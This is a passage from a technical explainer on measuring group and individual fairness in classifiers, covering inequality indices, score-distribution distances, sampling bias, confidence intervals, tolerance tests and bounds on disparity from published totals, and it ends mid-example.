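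On the COMPAS data, Speicher and colleagues found that a logistic regression had a total index of nearly 0.6 at its worst cut-off, while the between-group part, with groups defined by race and sex, never exceeded about 0.01. The between-group share grew as they divided people into more groups, and it must reach 100% when each person is a separate group.

They then trained 21 logistic regressions under increasingly strict limits on a proxy for the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. The between-group part of inequality fell, as intended, but inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Under some of the limits, total inequality was higher than for the model without any limit. The experiment covers one method and one dataset, and the results are charts without values, but they show that total inequality can rise even when the between-group part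 falls.

Their theorem compares two classifiers at a given level of accuracy: the one with the smallest between-group inequality and the one with the smallest total inequality. If their between-group inequality differs, the first has the larger total, which is close to true by definition. The theorem does not show that making an ordinary classifier more equal between groups will raise its total inequality.

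*Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) found that recommender systems can also treat groups alike but individuals very differently. The study used four language models to recommend films, jobs and music, and scored how well the recommendations matched each user's later choices. It measured inequality in these scores with the Atkinson index, which is related to generalized entropy and runs from 0 to 1. For the most accurate film recommender, the index was 0.015 between 12 groups defined by gender, age and occupation, but 0.636 across individual users. About 62% of those users received no matching film, so much of the individual inequality reflects how often the recommender fails to recommend a matching film.

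### The choice of benefits

The weakest point of the index is how it assigns benefits. The values 0, 1 and 2 imply that an undeserved approval is as far above a correct decision as an undeserved rejection is below it. A borrower who gets a loan she cannot repay is therefore counted as receiving twice the benefit of a correct decision, though the loan may harm her.

Even with these values, the two kinds of error do not count equally, because the index divides by the average benefit. False positives raise that average and false negatives lower it. The effect also depends on α, as ten people with two errors show:

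| Errors | Index, α = 1 | Index, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two false negatives | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| One of each | 0.139 | 0.100 |
| Two false positives | 0.049 | 0.056 |

Two false negatives count 2.25 times as much as two false positives when α is 2, and more than four times as much when α is 1. When α is 0, a single false negative makes the index infinite.

In an appendix, Speicher and colleagues give an example in which the classifier with the lowest index labels everybody positive. The same thing happens in the running example, if the positive label is the desirable one:

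| Classifier | Error rate | Total index | Between-group part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.022 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 0.066 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.031 | 0.0001 |
| Everybody positive | 90% | 0.012 | 0 |

A classifier that is wrong about 90% of people gets the best score, because nearly all of them receive the same undeserved benefit. This result may be defensible if giving the benefit has no downside, which is true of few benefits. If the positive label is unfavorable, such as a predicted arrest, the benefits assigned to false positives and false negatives swap. The swap doubles the index for Classifier 2 to 0.132, although its predictions stay the same.

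Jin and colleagues make the benefits adjustable. They define the benefit as a(ŷ − y) + c, where c is the benefit of a correct prediction and a is the amount an error adds or subtracts. For ten people with one error of each kind, setting c to 2 and a to 1 reduces the index from 0.1 to 0.025. So an index of 0.1 means little unless the report also gives the benefits and α.

### Distances between score distributions

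Many organisations produce risk scores for others to use. A credit bureau, for example, may not know which cut-off each lender applies, and a lender may use the score to set an interest rate without any cut-off. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), who all work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, propose a measure for this situation in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*.

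The starting point is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each group's scores are a pile of earth spread along a line, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times how far it moves. It also equals the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves, which show the share of each group at or below each score.

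In this example, two groups of equal size contain only truly positive people. In group A, half score 40% and half score 80%. In group B, half score 40% and half score 60%. Matching the groups requires raising half of B's scores by 20 points, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. This is also the average gap in true positive rates over all cut-offs from 0 to 100%. The gap is 50 points for cut-offs between 60% and 80%, a fifth of the range, and zero elsewhere.

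Relabeling the scores changes the plain distance. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, note that even multiplying the scores by a constant affects it. An operator could hide a disparity by reporting every 80% as 61%, which would reduce the distance from 0.10 to 0.005 without changing anyone's rank.

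Becker and colleagues prevent this by weighting each cut-off by how many people have that score. The standardised distance is

average over s of |P(S > s | Y = y, G = A) − P(S > s | Y = y, G = B)|,

where S is a person's score and the cut-off s is the score of somebody picked at random from the whole population. In the example, a quarter of people score 60%, which is the only score that produces a gap when used as the cut-off. The standardised distance is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and it stays at 0.125 after the relabelling.

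A distance of 0.125 means that the gap averages 12.5 percentage points when a random person's score sets the cut-off. Among truly positive people, the distance is the average gap in true positive rates, and among truly negative people it is the average gap in false positive rates. If both are zero, equalized odds holds at every cut-off. Without conditioning on Y, the distance measures departures from equal selection rates. Absolute values hide which group is favoured, but an auditor can show this by splitting each distance into the part from cut-offs that favour one group and the part from cut-offs that favour the other.

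### Disparities that ROC curves miss

Analysts often judge scores by ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off varies. One common fairness measure is the area between two groups' ROC curves. But each curve depends only on how members rank within their group. If every score in one group fell by ten points, that group's curve would stay the same, although its members would do worse at any shared cut-off.

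Becker and colleagues compared the COMPAS scores of African-American and white defendants, reversing them so that a high score is favorable to the defendant.

| Measure | Value | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised distance, not rearrested | 0.161 | Yes |
| Standardised distance, rearrested | 0.154 | Yes |
| Difference in calibration | 0.034 | No |
| Area between ROC curves | 0.016 | No |
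| Area between cross-group ROC curves | 0.273 | Yes |

African-American defendants were worse off at every cut-off. The average gaps of about 16 and 15 points are smaller than the roughly 20-point gaps ProPublica found at its single cut-off. The ordinary ROC comparison shows almost no disparity, but a ROC measure that compares truly positive people in one group with truly negative people in the other does detect it, so the criticism applies mainly to comparisons within groups.

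Becker and colleagues also scored people in the Adult data for their chance of earning more than $50,000, with three models.

| Measure | Logistic regression | Logistic regression without sex | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, high earners | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| Distance, low earners | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
| Area between ROC curves | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.033 |

Both logistic regressions gave women lower true positive and false positive rates at every shared cut-off. Yet 98% of the area between the ROC curves was in women's favour, because the models separated high earners from low earners better among women. Removing sex from the model reduced both distances but left the ROC measure almost unchanged.

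One simulation moved the scores of the truly positive people in two groups further apart, and even the cross-group ROC measure did not change. These scores also moved away from those of the truly negative people, so a sensible cut-off would have separated the labels almost perfectly in both groups. The disparity therefore matters only if somebody uses a much higher cut-off or treats the score itself as a price.

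The standardised distance also has a weakness when scores set prices. It is the same whether two borrowers with neighbouring ranks have nearly equal scores or very different ones. Becker and colleagues expect users to adapt to a score's scale, but if a contract ties the interest rate to the score, the plain distance shows more directly how much one group overpays.

### A sparsity index for many groups

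Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, replace the largest gap between groups with a measure from signal processing. A list of numbers is sparse when a few of them account for most of the total. If the list contains one rate for each group, a sparser list means more inequality. For d groups with rates w, their PQ Index is

PQ = 1 − d^(1/q − 1/p) × ‖w‖p/‖w‖q, where ‖w‖p = (Σ w^p)^(1/p).

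They mostly set p to 1 and q to 2. The index is then one minus the average rate divided by the root mean square of the rates. It is zero when all the rates are equal and reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/√d when only one is above zero. That maximum is 0.29 for two groups and 0.86 for 50, so index values for different numbers of groups are not directly comparable.

With these settings, PQ is a transformation of an existing measure. If E is the generalized entropy index of the same rates, with α = 2 and every group weighted equally, then PQ = 1 − 1/√(1 + 2E), so the two always rank classifiers in the same order.

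Sheng and colleagues defend the index by six properties that it shares with the Gini index. The largest gap has only two of them.

| Property | Meaning | Does the largest gap have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving part of a higher value to a lower one reduces the index | No |
| Scaling | Multiplying all values by the same number changes nothing | No |
| Rising tide | Adding the same amount to all values reduces the index | No |
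| Cloning | Duplicating the whole list changes nothing | Yes |
| Bill Gates | Raising a value that is already large enough increases the index | Yes |
| Babies | Adding a zero to the list increases the index | No |

These properties make sense for incomes, but "rising tide" is questionable for error rates. Classifier 1 has false positive rates of 2% and 6%, which give an index of 0.106. Adding 18 percentage points to both rates would reduce the index to 0.004, even though everybody would be worse off. Like a ratio, the index also depends on whether it is calculated from rates of errors or of correct predictions. Classifier 2 has the lowest index of the three for false positive rates (0.008 against 0.106) and the highest for true negative rates (0.0008 against 0.0002).

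For equalized odds, Sheng and colleagues average each group's true and false positive rates before they compare groups. A gap in one rate can then cancel an opposite gap in the other, as in AIF360's signed average, so it is safer to calculate the index separately for each rate.

In experiments on five real classification datasets, the PQ Index and the largest gap mostly showed similar trade-offs between accuracy and fairness for bias-reduction methods. Replacing the PQ Index with the Gini index also changed little. The PQ Index and the largest gap differed in tests of equal selection rates with many groups. As Sheng and colleagues added intermediate groups to simulated data, the largest gap stayed level while the PQ Index fell. When they divided the Adult data into up to 50 groups, the largest gap sometimes jumped because a small group contained only one of the two labels, and the PQ Index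 was steadier.

That steadiness is a drawback, because the index barely changed in the simulation when some methods equalised error rates across most groups but failed for a few. In the earlier example of ten groups with false positive rates of 15% or 5%, the index is 0.106 whether one group or five have the higher rate. With one group in a hundred at 15%, it drops to 0.019.

The index is also unstable when rates are close to zero. Sheng and colleagues suggest replacing each rate w with e^w, which they acknowledge is a rough remedy. But the ratio of e^w for two groups depends only on the gap between their rates, so the transformed index also depends on gaps and loses the scaling property.

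### When to use these measures

Error rates are the natural starting point when a classifier has a fixed cut-off and the auditor wants to know whom its mistakes affect. A standardised distance is better when the cut-off is unknown or varies between users, and a plain distance is better when the score itself determines what people pay or receive.

Both need reliable labels to measure departures from equalized odds. Where the labels may reflect past discrimination, an auditor can compare the groups' score distributions instead. Verger, Fan and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness*, do this for models that predict whether students will pass a course. Their measure, MADD, sorts predicted probabilities into bins and adds up the absolute differences between the two groups' shares in each bin. It ranges from 0 to 2, and even a perfect model can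 get a high value when base rates differ.

An inequality index is most useful when each person's outcome already has a meaningful size and differences within groups matter. *Fairboard* (2026) applies seven such indices to how well healthcare models perform for individual patients, which avoids inventing a benefit for each kind of error. For ordinary yes-or-no decisions, an index needs those invented benefits, which is a strong reason to prefer error rates. With dozens of groups, the PQ Index or the more familiar coefficient of variation can summarise the overall spread, but the auditor should report the worst group's rate beside it.

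## Estimating the degree from a limited sample

All the measures so far use each group's true error rates. An auditor usually estimates these from a sample, and chance makes the estimates differ across groups even when the true rates are equal. Suppose that ten groups all have a false positive rate of 10%, and an auditor checks 100 truly negative people from each. The gap between the highest and lowest rates in the sample will average about 9 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

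### Why estimates come out too high

Each group's estimated rate is right on average, but here a single sample typically puts it about three points too high or too low. Subtracting the lowest estimate from the highest tends to overstate the gap, because the highest is likely to be an overestimate and the lowest an underestimate. If the true rates are equal, chance can only push the gap above zero. This bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

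| Groups | Truly negative people per group | Average gap when the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 points |
| 50 | 100 | 13.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |

Other measures have the same problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six, including the largest gap, the largest ratio, the variance across groups and the generalized entropy index. It simulated 5,000 people divided evenly among 5 to 150 groups, 1,000 times for each setting. All six measures were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. An auditor who compares disparities across 15 age groups with disparities across 40 languages could therefore wrongly conclude that language is the bigger problem.

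Lum and colleagues recommend the variance because its bias has an exact formula. The expected variance of the estimated rates is the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups. For a group with n people and an estimated rate r, the sampling variance is about r(1 − r)/n, so

corrected variance = variance of the estimated rates − average of r(1 − r)/n.

In the ten-group example, both terms on the right average about 0.0009, so the corrected variance averages about zero. When an estimate is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero, which brings back a little upward bias when the groups' error rates are nearly equal.

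The correction was tested on 100 groups with about 5,000 people in total. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and the classifier's true accuracy was either 80% for every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90% across groups. The corrected estimates centred on the true value in all four combinations of group size and accuracy. However, the variance is an average over groups, so it can be small even when one group fares badly.

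### How many people a group needs

The sample size that matters for an error rate is the number of people with the relevant true label. With n such people in each of two groups and error rates near p, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

At an error rate of 10%, a margin of five points takes about 277 people per group, two points takes 1,729, and one point takes 6,915. If only 10% of a group is truly positive, finding 277 truly positive people means sampling about 2,770 members. An auditor who already knows the true labels can save effort by sampling more heavily from the rarer label. This does not distort the error rates, but the auditor then needs another source for the population shares used to calculate DCP.

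The formula fails when a group has no errors, because it gives that group's error rate a margin of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For 20 people with no errors, it runs from 0% to 16%. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use it in *meval*, their software for checking medical imaging models.

A margin of error does not account for bias in how the sample was chosen. If a company hands over only its easiest cases, adding more of them will not remove that bias. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore argues for starting from a probability sample, in which every case has a known chance of selection.

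### Intervals for gaps and ratios

For two groups with estimated rates r₁ and r₂ and sample sizes n₁ and n₂, the usual 95% interval for the gap is

(r₁ − r₂) ± 1.96 × √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂).

For ratios, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, use the delta method. It treats the ratio as a straight line close to the estimated rates, which turns the uncertainty in the rates into an uncertainty in the ratio. Their interval extends equally far above and below the estimate. When errors are few, it is usually better to apply the method to the logarithm of the ratio, since a ratio cannot fall below zero. With x₁ and x₂ errors in the two groups, the auditor then multiplies and divides the ratio by

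exp(1.96 × √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)).

If the 10,000 people in the running example were a random sample, the intervals for false positive rates would be these:

| Classifier | Gap | 95% interval | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 2.9 to 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 to 3.8 |
| 2 | 6 points | 3.8 to 8.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| 3 | 4 points | 3.2 to 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 to 4.2 |

The ratio is least certain for Classifier 3, which has only 36 false positives in group B. The false negative rates are equal in the sample, but group B has only 200 truly positive people, so the interval for the gap between the rates runs from −6.2 to +6.2 points.

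A confidence interval can also show that an apparent violation is uncertain. Besse and colleagues examined German credit data in which one group's rate of favorable outcomes was 0.77 times the other's. This is below the 0.8 that the American four-fifths rule requires, but the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the data do not establish whether the true ratio is below 0.8. For error rates, an auditor should start from the plain ratio of the two groups' rates, because the definition printed in the paper divides each rate by a population share a second time.

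### The bootstrap

Many measures have no simple formula for an interval. The bootstrap handles most of them by treating the sample as if it were the population:

1. From each group's sample, draw the same number of people at random, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the measure on this new sample.
3. Repeat both steps a thousand times or more.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

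Bootstrapping works well for a signed gap between two large groups, but badly for measures with an upward bias, because resampling adds random variation to that already in the original sample. In the ten-group example, the average gap over the bootstrap samples would be about 13 points, further from the true value of zero than the original 9.

Lum and colleagues found the same problem with the variance, even after their correction. They derived a double correction, which subtracts the average of r(1 − r)(2/n − 1/n²) from the variance in each bootstrap sample, where r is now the rate in that sample. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations.

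| Group sizes | True rates | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then trained a classifier on the Adult income data and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both attributes, which suggested a clear disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, too little to establish much about that group.

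Another check is a permutation test, in which the auditor repeatedly shuffles the group labels among people with the same true label and recalculates the measure. This shows how large the measure would be if groups made no difference. With ten groups of 100, chance alone would keep the largest gap below roughly 13 points 95% of the time. This chance level is worth publishing beside any measure that cannot be negative.

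### Many subgroups at once

If an auditor calculates 20 independent 95% intervals, there is a 64% chance that at least one misses its true value. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method whose bounds on disparity hold for all subgroups at once. A subgroup's disparity is its error rate minus a target, such as the overall error rate.

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the whole dataset and recalculate every disparity.
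2. For each subgroup, find how far the new disparity exceeds the original, and divide by a scale that is larger for smaller groups.
3. Record the largest of these scaled errors.
4. Repeat many times, and find the value t that 95% of the recorded errors stay below.
5. Set each subgroup's lower bound at its original disparity minus t times its scale.

Because t allows for the worst error in any subgroup, all the bounds hold at once about 95% of the time in large samples. The method also accounts for overlap between subgroups, such as women and young women, so it wastes less data than treating every comparison as separate. In the experiments, the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of a group's size for groups above 1% of the data. Below 1%, halving a group's size quadruples its margin.

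In simulations by Cherian and Candès, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held 81% to 87% of the time with 100 to 400 observations, and 88% to 91% with 1,600. These results are less reassuring than their description of the loss of reliability in small samples as minimal.

A weaker guarantee is enough when the aim is to find groups that deserve a closer look. Cherian and Candès limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. They rank the subgroups from smallest p-value to largest and compare the k-th p-value with 10% × k/(number of subgroups). They flag every subgroup up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. Among 6,781 defendants in the COMPAS data, they looked for combinations of race, sex and age with false positive rates more than five percentage points above average. The method flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under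 25. Among African-American defendants, it flagged the younger ones, a pattern that a comparison by race alone would miss.

Sutariya and Petersen reduce the number of comparisons by testing each subgroup against people who differ from it on every attribute. For example, they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over. This leaves out older women and younger men, so the subgroup is not compared with everyone else.

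### Testing against a tolerance

A large enough sample makes even a tiny gap statistically significant, so an auditor who has set a tolerance, such as five percentage points, can test the gap against it instead of against zero. The two ways to do this place the burden of proof on different parties.

| Test | Starting assumption | What a significant result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | The gap is zero | The gap is not zero |
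| Violation | The gap is within the tolerance | The gap exceeds the tolerance |
| Equivalence | The gap is at or beyond the tolerance | The gap is within the tolerance |

With too little data, a company can pass a violation test but not an equivalence test. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, favour the equivalence test for regulators because the company must show that it complies. The classifier passes at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the tolerance. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each direction. The classifier fails if the interval lies entirely outside the tolerance, and the result is "insufficient information" if the interval crosses the limit. Huang and Hooker tested premiums quoted by 34 Illinois car insurers, and all of them failed. Drivers in areas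 with mostly minority residents paid $34 to $158 more a year than drivers in white areas with comparable risk.

With a tolerance of five points, the running example gives these results:

| Comparison | 90% interval for the gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1, false positives | 3.0 to just under 5.0 | Pass |
| Classifier 2, false positives | 4.1 to 7.9 | Insufficient information |
| Classifier 3, false positives | 3.3 to 4.7 | Pass |
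| All three, false negatives | −5.2 to +5.2 | Insufficient information |

None of the three can pass the test for equalized odds as a whole, because the sample has too few truly positive people to estimate the false negative rates precisely enough. Requiring both error rates to pass needs no adjustment for multiple tests, since a classifier that is unfair on either rate has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that rate. An auditor who declares a violation whenever either rate fails does need to adjust.

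Huang and Hooker also give a formula for the sample size. If two groups have error rates near 10%, the tolerance is five percentage points and the true gap is two, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,240 people with the relevant label in each group. If the true gap is four points, it requires about 11,100. For a true gap of zero, the formula gives 445, but that figure accounts for only one of the two one-sided tests. With 445 people per group, the chance of passing is about 60%, and reaching 80% requires about 617.

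In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) calculate a lower bound on the disparity to prove a violation. A bound above the tolerance certifies a violation. A bound between zero and the tolerance shows that there is a disparity in the suspected direction, but not that it exceeds the tolerance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) extends this kind of test to tolerances with different limits in each direction.

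Tang and colleagues also propose more sensitive tests for early screening, where missing a violation is worse than a false alarm. Part of the evidence in these tests comes from comparing one half of the group's sample with the other half, which carries no information about the disparity. With their settings, the more powerful version raises an alarm for 5% of groups well inside the tolerance, however small the disparity, and for 12.6% of groups exactly at the limit. If the true disparity is two standard errors above the tolerance, their formula gives a 74% chance of detecting it. For screening, it is simpler to use their ordinary certification test, which would detect the same disparity 80% of the time if the auditor accepted the same 12.6% false alarm rate at the limit.

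These tests assume the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. An auditor who keeps adding cases until the result becomes significant will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tolerance tests for audits that collect predictions step by step.

### Small and intersectional groups

Combining attributes quickly produces groups that are too small for most of these methods. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examined predictions of death among hospital patients in 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The groups had between 9 and 817 patients, but the median number of deaths per group was five. The share of deaths that the model predicted ranged from 33% to 100% across the groups. But in a group with five deaths, a model that predicts four of them has an estimated rate of 80% and a 95% Wilson interval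 from 38% to 96%.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) choose a method based on the size of the group. They mostly study selection rates, but the approach also works for error rates. They count positive and negative predictions inside and outside the group and use a standard interval if all four counts are at least 30. Otherwise they use a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the rates. Their default prior treats every rate as equally likely, which pulls estimates for small groups towards 50%. A group with no false positives among five truly negative people would get an estimated false positive rate of 14%, so a prior based on similar classifiers would often be better.

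They also calculate when a group is too small to test. If 90% of all predictions are negative, a group needs at least 35 members, even if all its predictions are negative, before a test can detect that it gets too few positive ones. They repeated the audit on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group, the audit flagged unfairness in about half the splits when it used a fixed limit of ten points, and in none when it used their test. The test may have been consistent partly because it can detect so little in a group that small.

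Another approach borrows information from other groups. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* pulls each group's estimate towards the pattern across all groups, and pulls hardest where the group's own data are weakest. In a simple version, the weight on the group's own rate is

true variance between groups/(true variance between groups + the group's sampling variance).

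Suppose that true error rates average 10% and typically vary by three points between groups. The observed rate for a group of 20 then gets a weight of about one sixth, so a rate of 25% is adjusted to 12.5%. Adjusted estimates are more accurate on average, but they can hide a small group that the classifier treats much worse. The auditor should publish the unadjusted rate as well.

### How sampling error affects DCP

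An error in the estimated distribution can cause a larger error in DCP, although Sabato and colleagues state in their 2025 paper that the error in DCP is at most as large, because DCP is a share of the population.

Suppose ten equal groups of people all share one true label, and the classifier misclassifies 10% of each group. DCP is zero. If one group's error rate then falls to zero, the predictions change for 1% of the population. With the baseline still at 10%, that whole group deviates, which is 10% of the population. With a baseline of zero, 10% of each of the other nine groups deviates, which is 9% of the population. No other baseline gives a lower figure, so DCP rises from zero to 9%, nine times the share of predictions that changed.

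The multiple has no upper limit. With 100 groups and an error rate of 1%, the same kind of change affects 0.01% of predictions and raises DCP to 0.99%, which is 99 times as much. The problem arises when a kind of prediction disappears from a group altogether. If one of the ten groups has an error rate of 20% instead of zero, 1% of predictions still change, but DCP rises only to 1.1%.

Small samples often produce such zeros. A group of 20 people with a true error rate of 10% shows no errors about 12% of the time, and among ten such groups there is a 73% chance that at least one shows none. If the classifier treats ten groups identically, the true DCP is zero, but the estimate averages nearly 9% with 20 people per group, nearly 5% with 100, and about 1.6% with 1,000. Chance zeros may partly explain why some of the census classifiers had a DCP equal to their error rate, since a small state can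 have no mistakes on a rare label by luck.

Sampling error matters less with two large groups, but it still biases the estimate upward. If the running example were a sample, chance differences in false negative rates would add about 0.16 percentage points to DCP on average, compared with Classifier 1's total of 0.73%.

An auditor can calculate a chance level for DCP by shuffling group labels, as with other measures. A stricter approach is to find the smallest DCP that fits the data. Sabato and colleagues (2022) suggest replacing exact values with ranges when calculating the lowest possible error of a fair classifier, and the same can be done for DCP. The auditor gives every rate an interval, using bounds that hold for all groups together, and finds the lowest DCP consistent with those intervals. If nine groups have observed error rates of 10% and a tenth group of 20 has no errors, the lowest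 DCP is zero, because a true rate of 10% is plausible for the tenth group as well.

### Reporting a wide interval

A wide interval still rules some things out. If the gap in false negative rates lies between −2 and +18 points, one group is unlikely to be much better off than the other, but it could be much worse off. The report should state this in words, along with the interval and the number of people with each true label. With a tolerance of five points, the outcome is "insufficient information", and the sample-size formula can show roughly how many more cases are needed to reach a conclusion.

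Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. An auditor who sets a minimum group size should list the excluded groups with their raw counts. Merging small groups is reasonable if the auditor decides which ones to merge before seeing the results. Otherwise, it is easy to hide a disparity by combining a badly treated group with a well-treated one.

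## Bounding the degree from published totals

An outsider auditing a classifier may have no individual predictions. Sabato and Yom-Tov give the example of a US health insurer that uses a secret method to decide who is at risk of diabetes. The insurer publishes only the number of people it labels "at risk" in each state, and government agencies publish how common diabetes is in each state. An outsider can use these figures to prove that the classifier violates equalized odds and to put a minimum on the size of the violation, even without knowing which people the insurer classified correctly.

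### Two regions

Sabato and Yom-Tov explain the idea with two regions of equal size.

| Region | Truly positive | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 30% | 50% |
| Right | 70% | 70% |

In Left, the predicted share exceeds the true share by 20 points, so at least 20% of the people there are false positives. Right may have no errors, so the smallest possible error rate across the whole population is 10%. But a classifier with this minimum error rate treats the regions unequally, with a false positive rate of 29% in Left (20 of every 70 truly negative people) and zero in Right.

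Now suppose that the error rates are the same in both regions. In any group,

predicted share = TPR × true share + FPR × (1 − true share),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The totals give two equations:

- 0.3 × TPR + 0.7 × FPR = 0.5
- 0.7 × TPR + 0.3 × FPR = 0.7

The only solution is a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 35%. The classifier is then wrong about 29% of people in Left and 21% in Right, or 25% overall. A company that published these totals could not truthfully claim both equal error rates and 80% accuracy.

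### The smallest DCP that fits the totals

The formula for the predicted share is linear in the true share, so if error rates are equal across groups, plotting each group's predicted share against its true share puts every group on one straight line. The line's height is the false positive rate at a true share of 0% and the true positive rate at a true share of 100%, so both heights must lie between 0% and 100%.

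If a third region of the same size had 50% of people truly positive and 50% predicted positive, no classifier with equal error rates could have produced these totals, because the line through Left and Right gives 60% predicted positive for that region.

Sabato and Yom-Tov find the lowest DCP among all sets of group error rates that fit the totals. In the three-region example, that minimum is about 3.9%. Left and Right follow the pattern already calculated, while the third region has a true positive rate of 65% instead of 85%. The classifier's actual DCP may be much higher, but it cannot be lower if the totals are accurate. If they are inaccurate, for instance because they come from a small survey, a group can also miss the line by chance.

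### The trade-off between unfairness and error

The lowest DCP and the lowest error often require different error rates, so an outsider may want to know which combinations are possible. Sabato and Yom-Tov use their weighted average, discrepancy, for this:

discrepancy = β × DCP + (1 − β) × error.

The weight β runs from 0 to 1. If treating a person unfairly is three times as bad as making an error, β is 3/4. Minimising discrepancy at β = 0 gives the lowest possible error, and at β = 1 it gives the lowest possible DCP. Values of β in between trace a curve, and no classifier with the given totals can lie below it.

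In the two-region example, the solution with the lowest error has a DCP of 10% and an error of 10%. The fair solution has a DCP of zero and an error of 25%. At β = 0.6 both have a discrepancy of 0.10, and nothing that fits the totals has less. Rearranging gives

error ≥ 25% − 1.5 × DCP.

An upper bound on either the classifier's error or its DCP gives a lower bound on the other. If the company can show that the error is at most 16%, the DCP must be at least 6%. If it can show that the DCP is at most 2%, the error must be at least 22%.

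Sabato and Yom-Tov suggest using such a fact slightly differently, by taking the smallest β whose solution respects the known limit and reading off the other quantity. This can overstate the minimum, because minimizing a weighted average skips some possible combinations. With a DCP limit of 6%, their rule gives a minimum error of 18.6% in this example, but a classifier with a DCP of 5.4% and an error of 17.5% also fits the totals. Joining the solutions with straight lines is safer and gives a minimum error of 16%.

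### How to find the minimum

With two labels, each group has only one unknown. Once we choose its false positive rate, the totals fix its false negative rate. The algorithm uses this to avoid most of the search:

1. For a given baseline, try only four false positive rates in each group: the lowest and highest that the totals allow, the baseline's own rate, and the rate that makes the group's false negative rate match the baseline's. The discrepancy is made of straight pieces that bend upward, so its lowest point is at one of these four.
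2. Try only two kinds of baseline: a short list of pairs of extreme rates, and the baselines that exactly fit some group's totals.
3. The baselines that fit one group's totals lie along a line. Search each of these lines, taking smaller steps where the discrepancy can change quickly.
4. Keep the baseline with the lowest discrepancy.

The result is accurate to within a tolerance the user chooses. Trying every baseline on a grid would be much slower, because some cancers affect a few people in a million, and a grid fine enough to represent such rates would have about a trillion points.

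### Tests on Census data

Sabato and Yom-Tov tested how much of the true DCP this method recovers by training over 800 classifiers on the 1990 US Census. They took about 1.1 million people with a recorded state of work and turned the other attributes into 410 yes-or-no prediction tasks. For each task, they trained a linear classifier and a decision tree on half of the data, then used the other half to compare the true DCP across states with the bound from the totals alone.

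For the median linear classifier, the bound was 48% of the true DCP, and for the median tree it was 23%. It was at least 10% of the true DCP for 97% of classifiers overall. The abstract describes these results as confirming that the bound is tight, which is too strong because the bound misses more than three quarters of the violation for half of the trees. Still, a lower bound of 3% is useful to a regulator who would object to 2%, even if the true figure is 12%.

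The bound is so loose because totals show only the difference between false positives and false negatives. If a state has 1,000 of each, its predicted share equals its true share, just as it would with no errors. Trees may do worse because their two kinds of error offset each other within states more often. Sabato and Yom-Tov conjecture instead that trees do worse because they make decisions locally and may be inherently less fair, but a less fair classifier need not have a looser bound.

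### Cancer searches and election polls

Sabato and Yom-Tov also applied the method to a case where nobody could check the answer. They wanted to recruit patients for an anonymous study by finding Bing users who appeared to have cancer. For each of 18 cancers, a simple classifier labelled users positive if they had searched in the first half of 2019 for a phrase such as "diagnosed with" followed by the cancer's name. It excluded searches that mentioned relatives, dogs or cats, and questions such as "do I have" the disease. They used each state's published incidence rates as the true totals.

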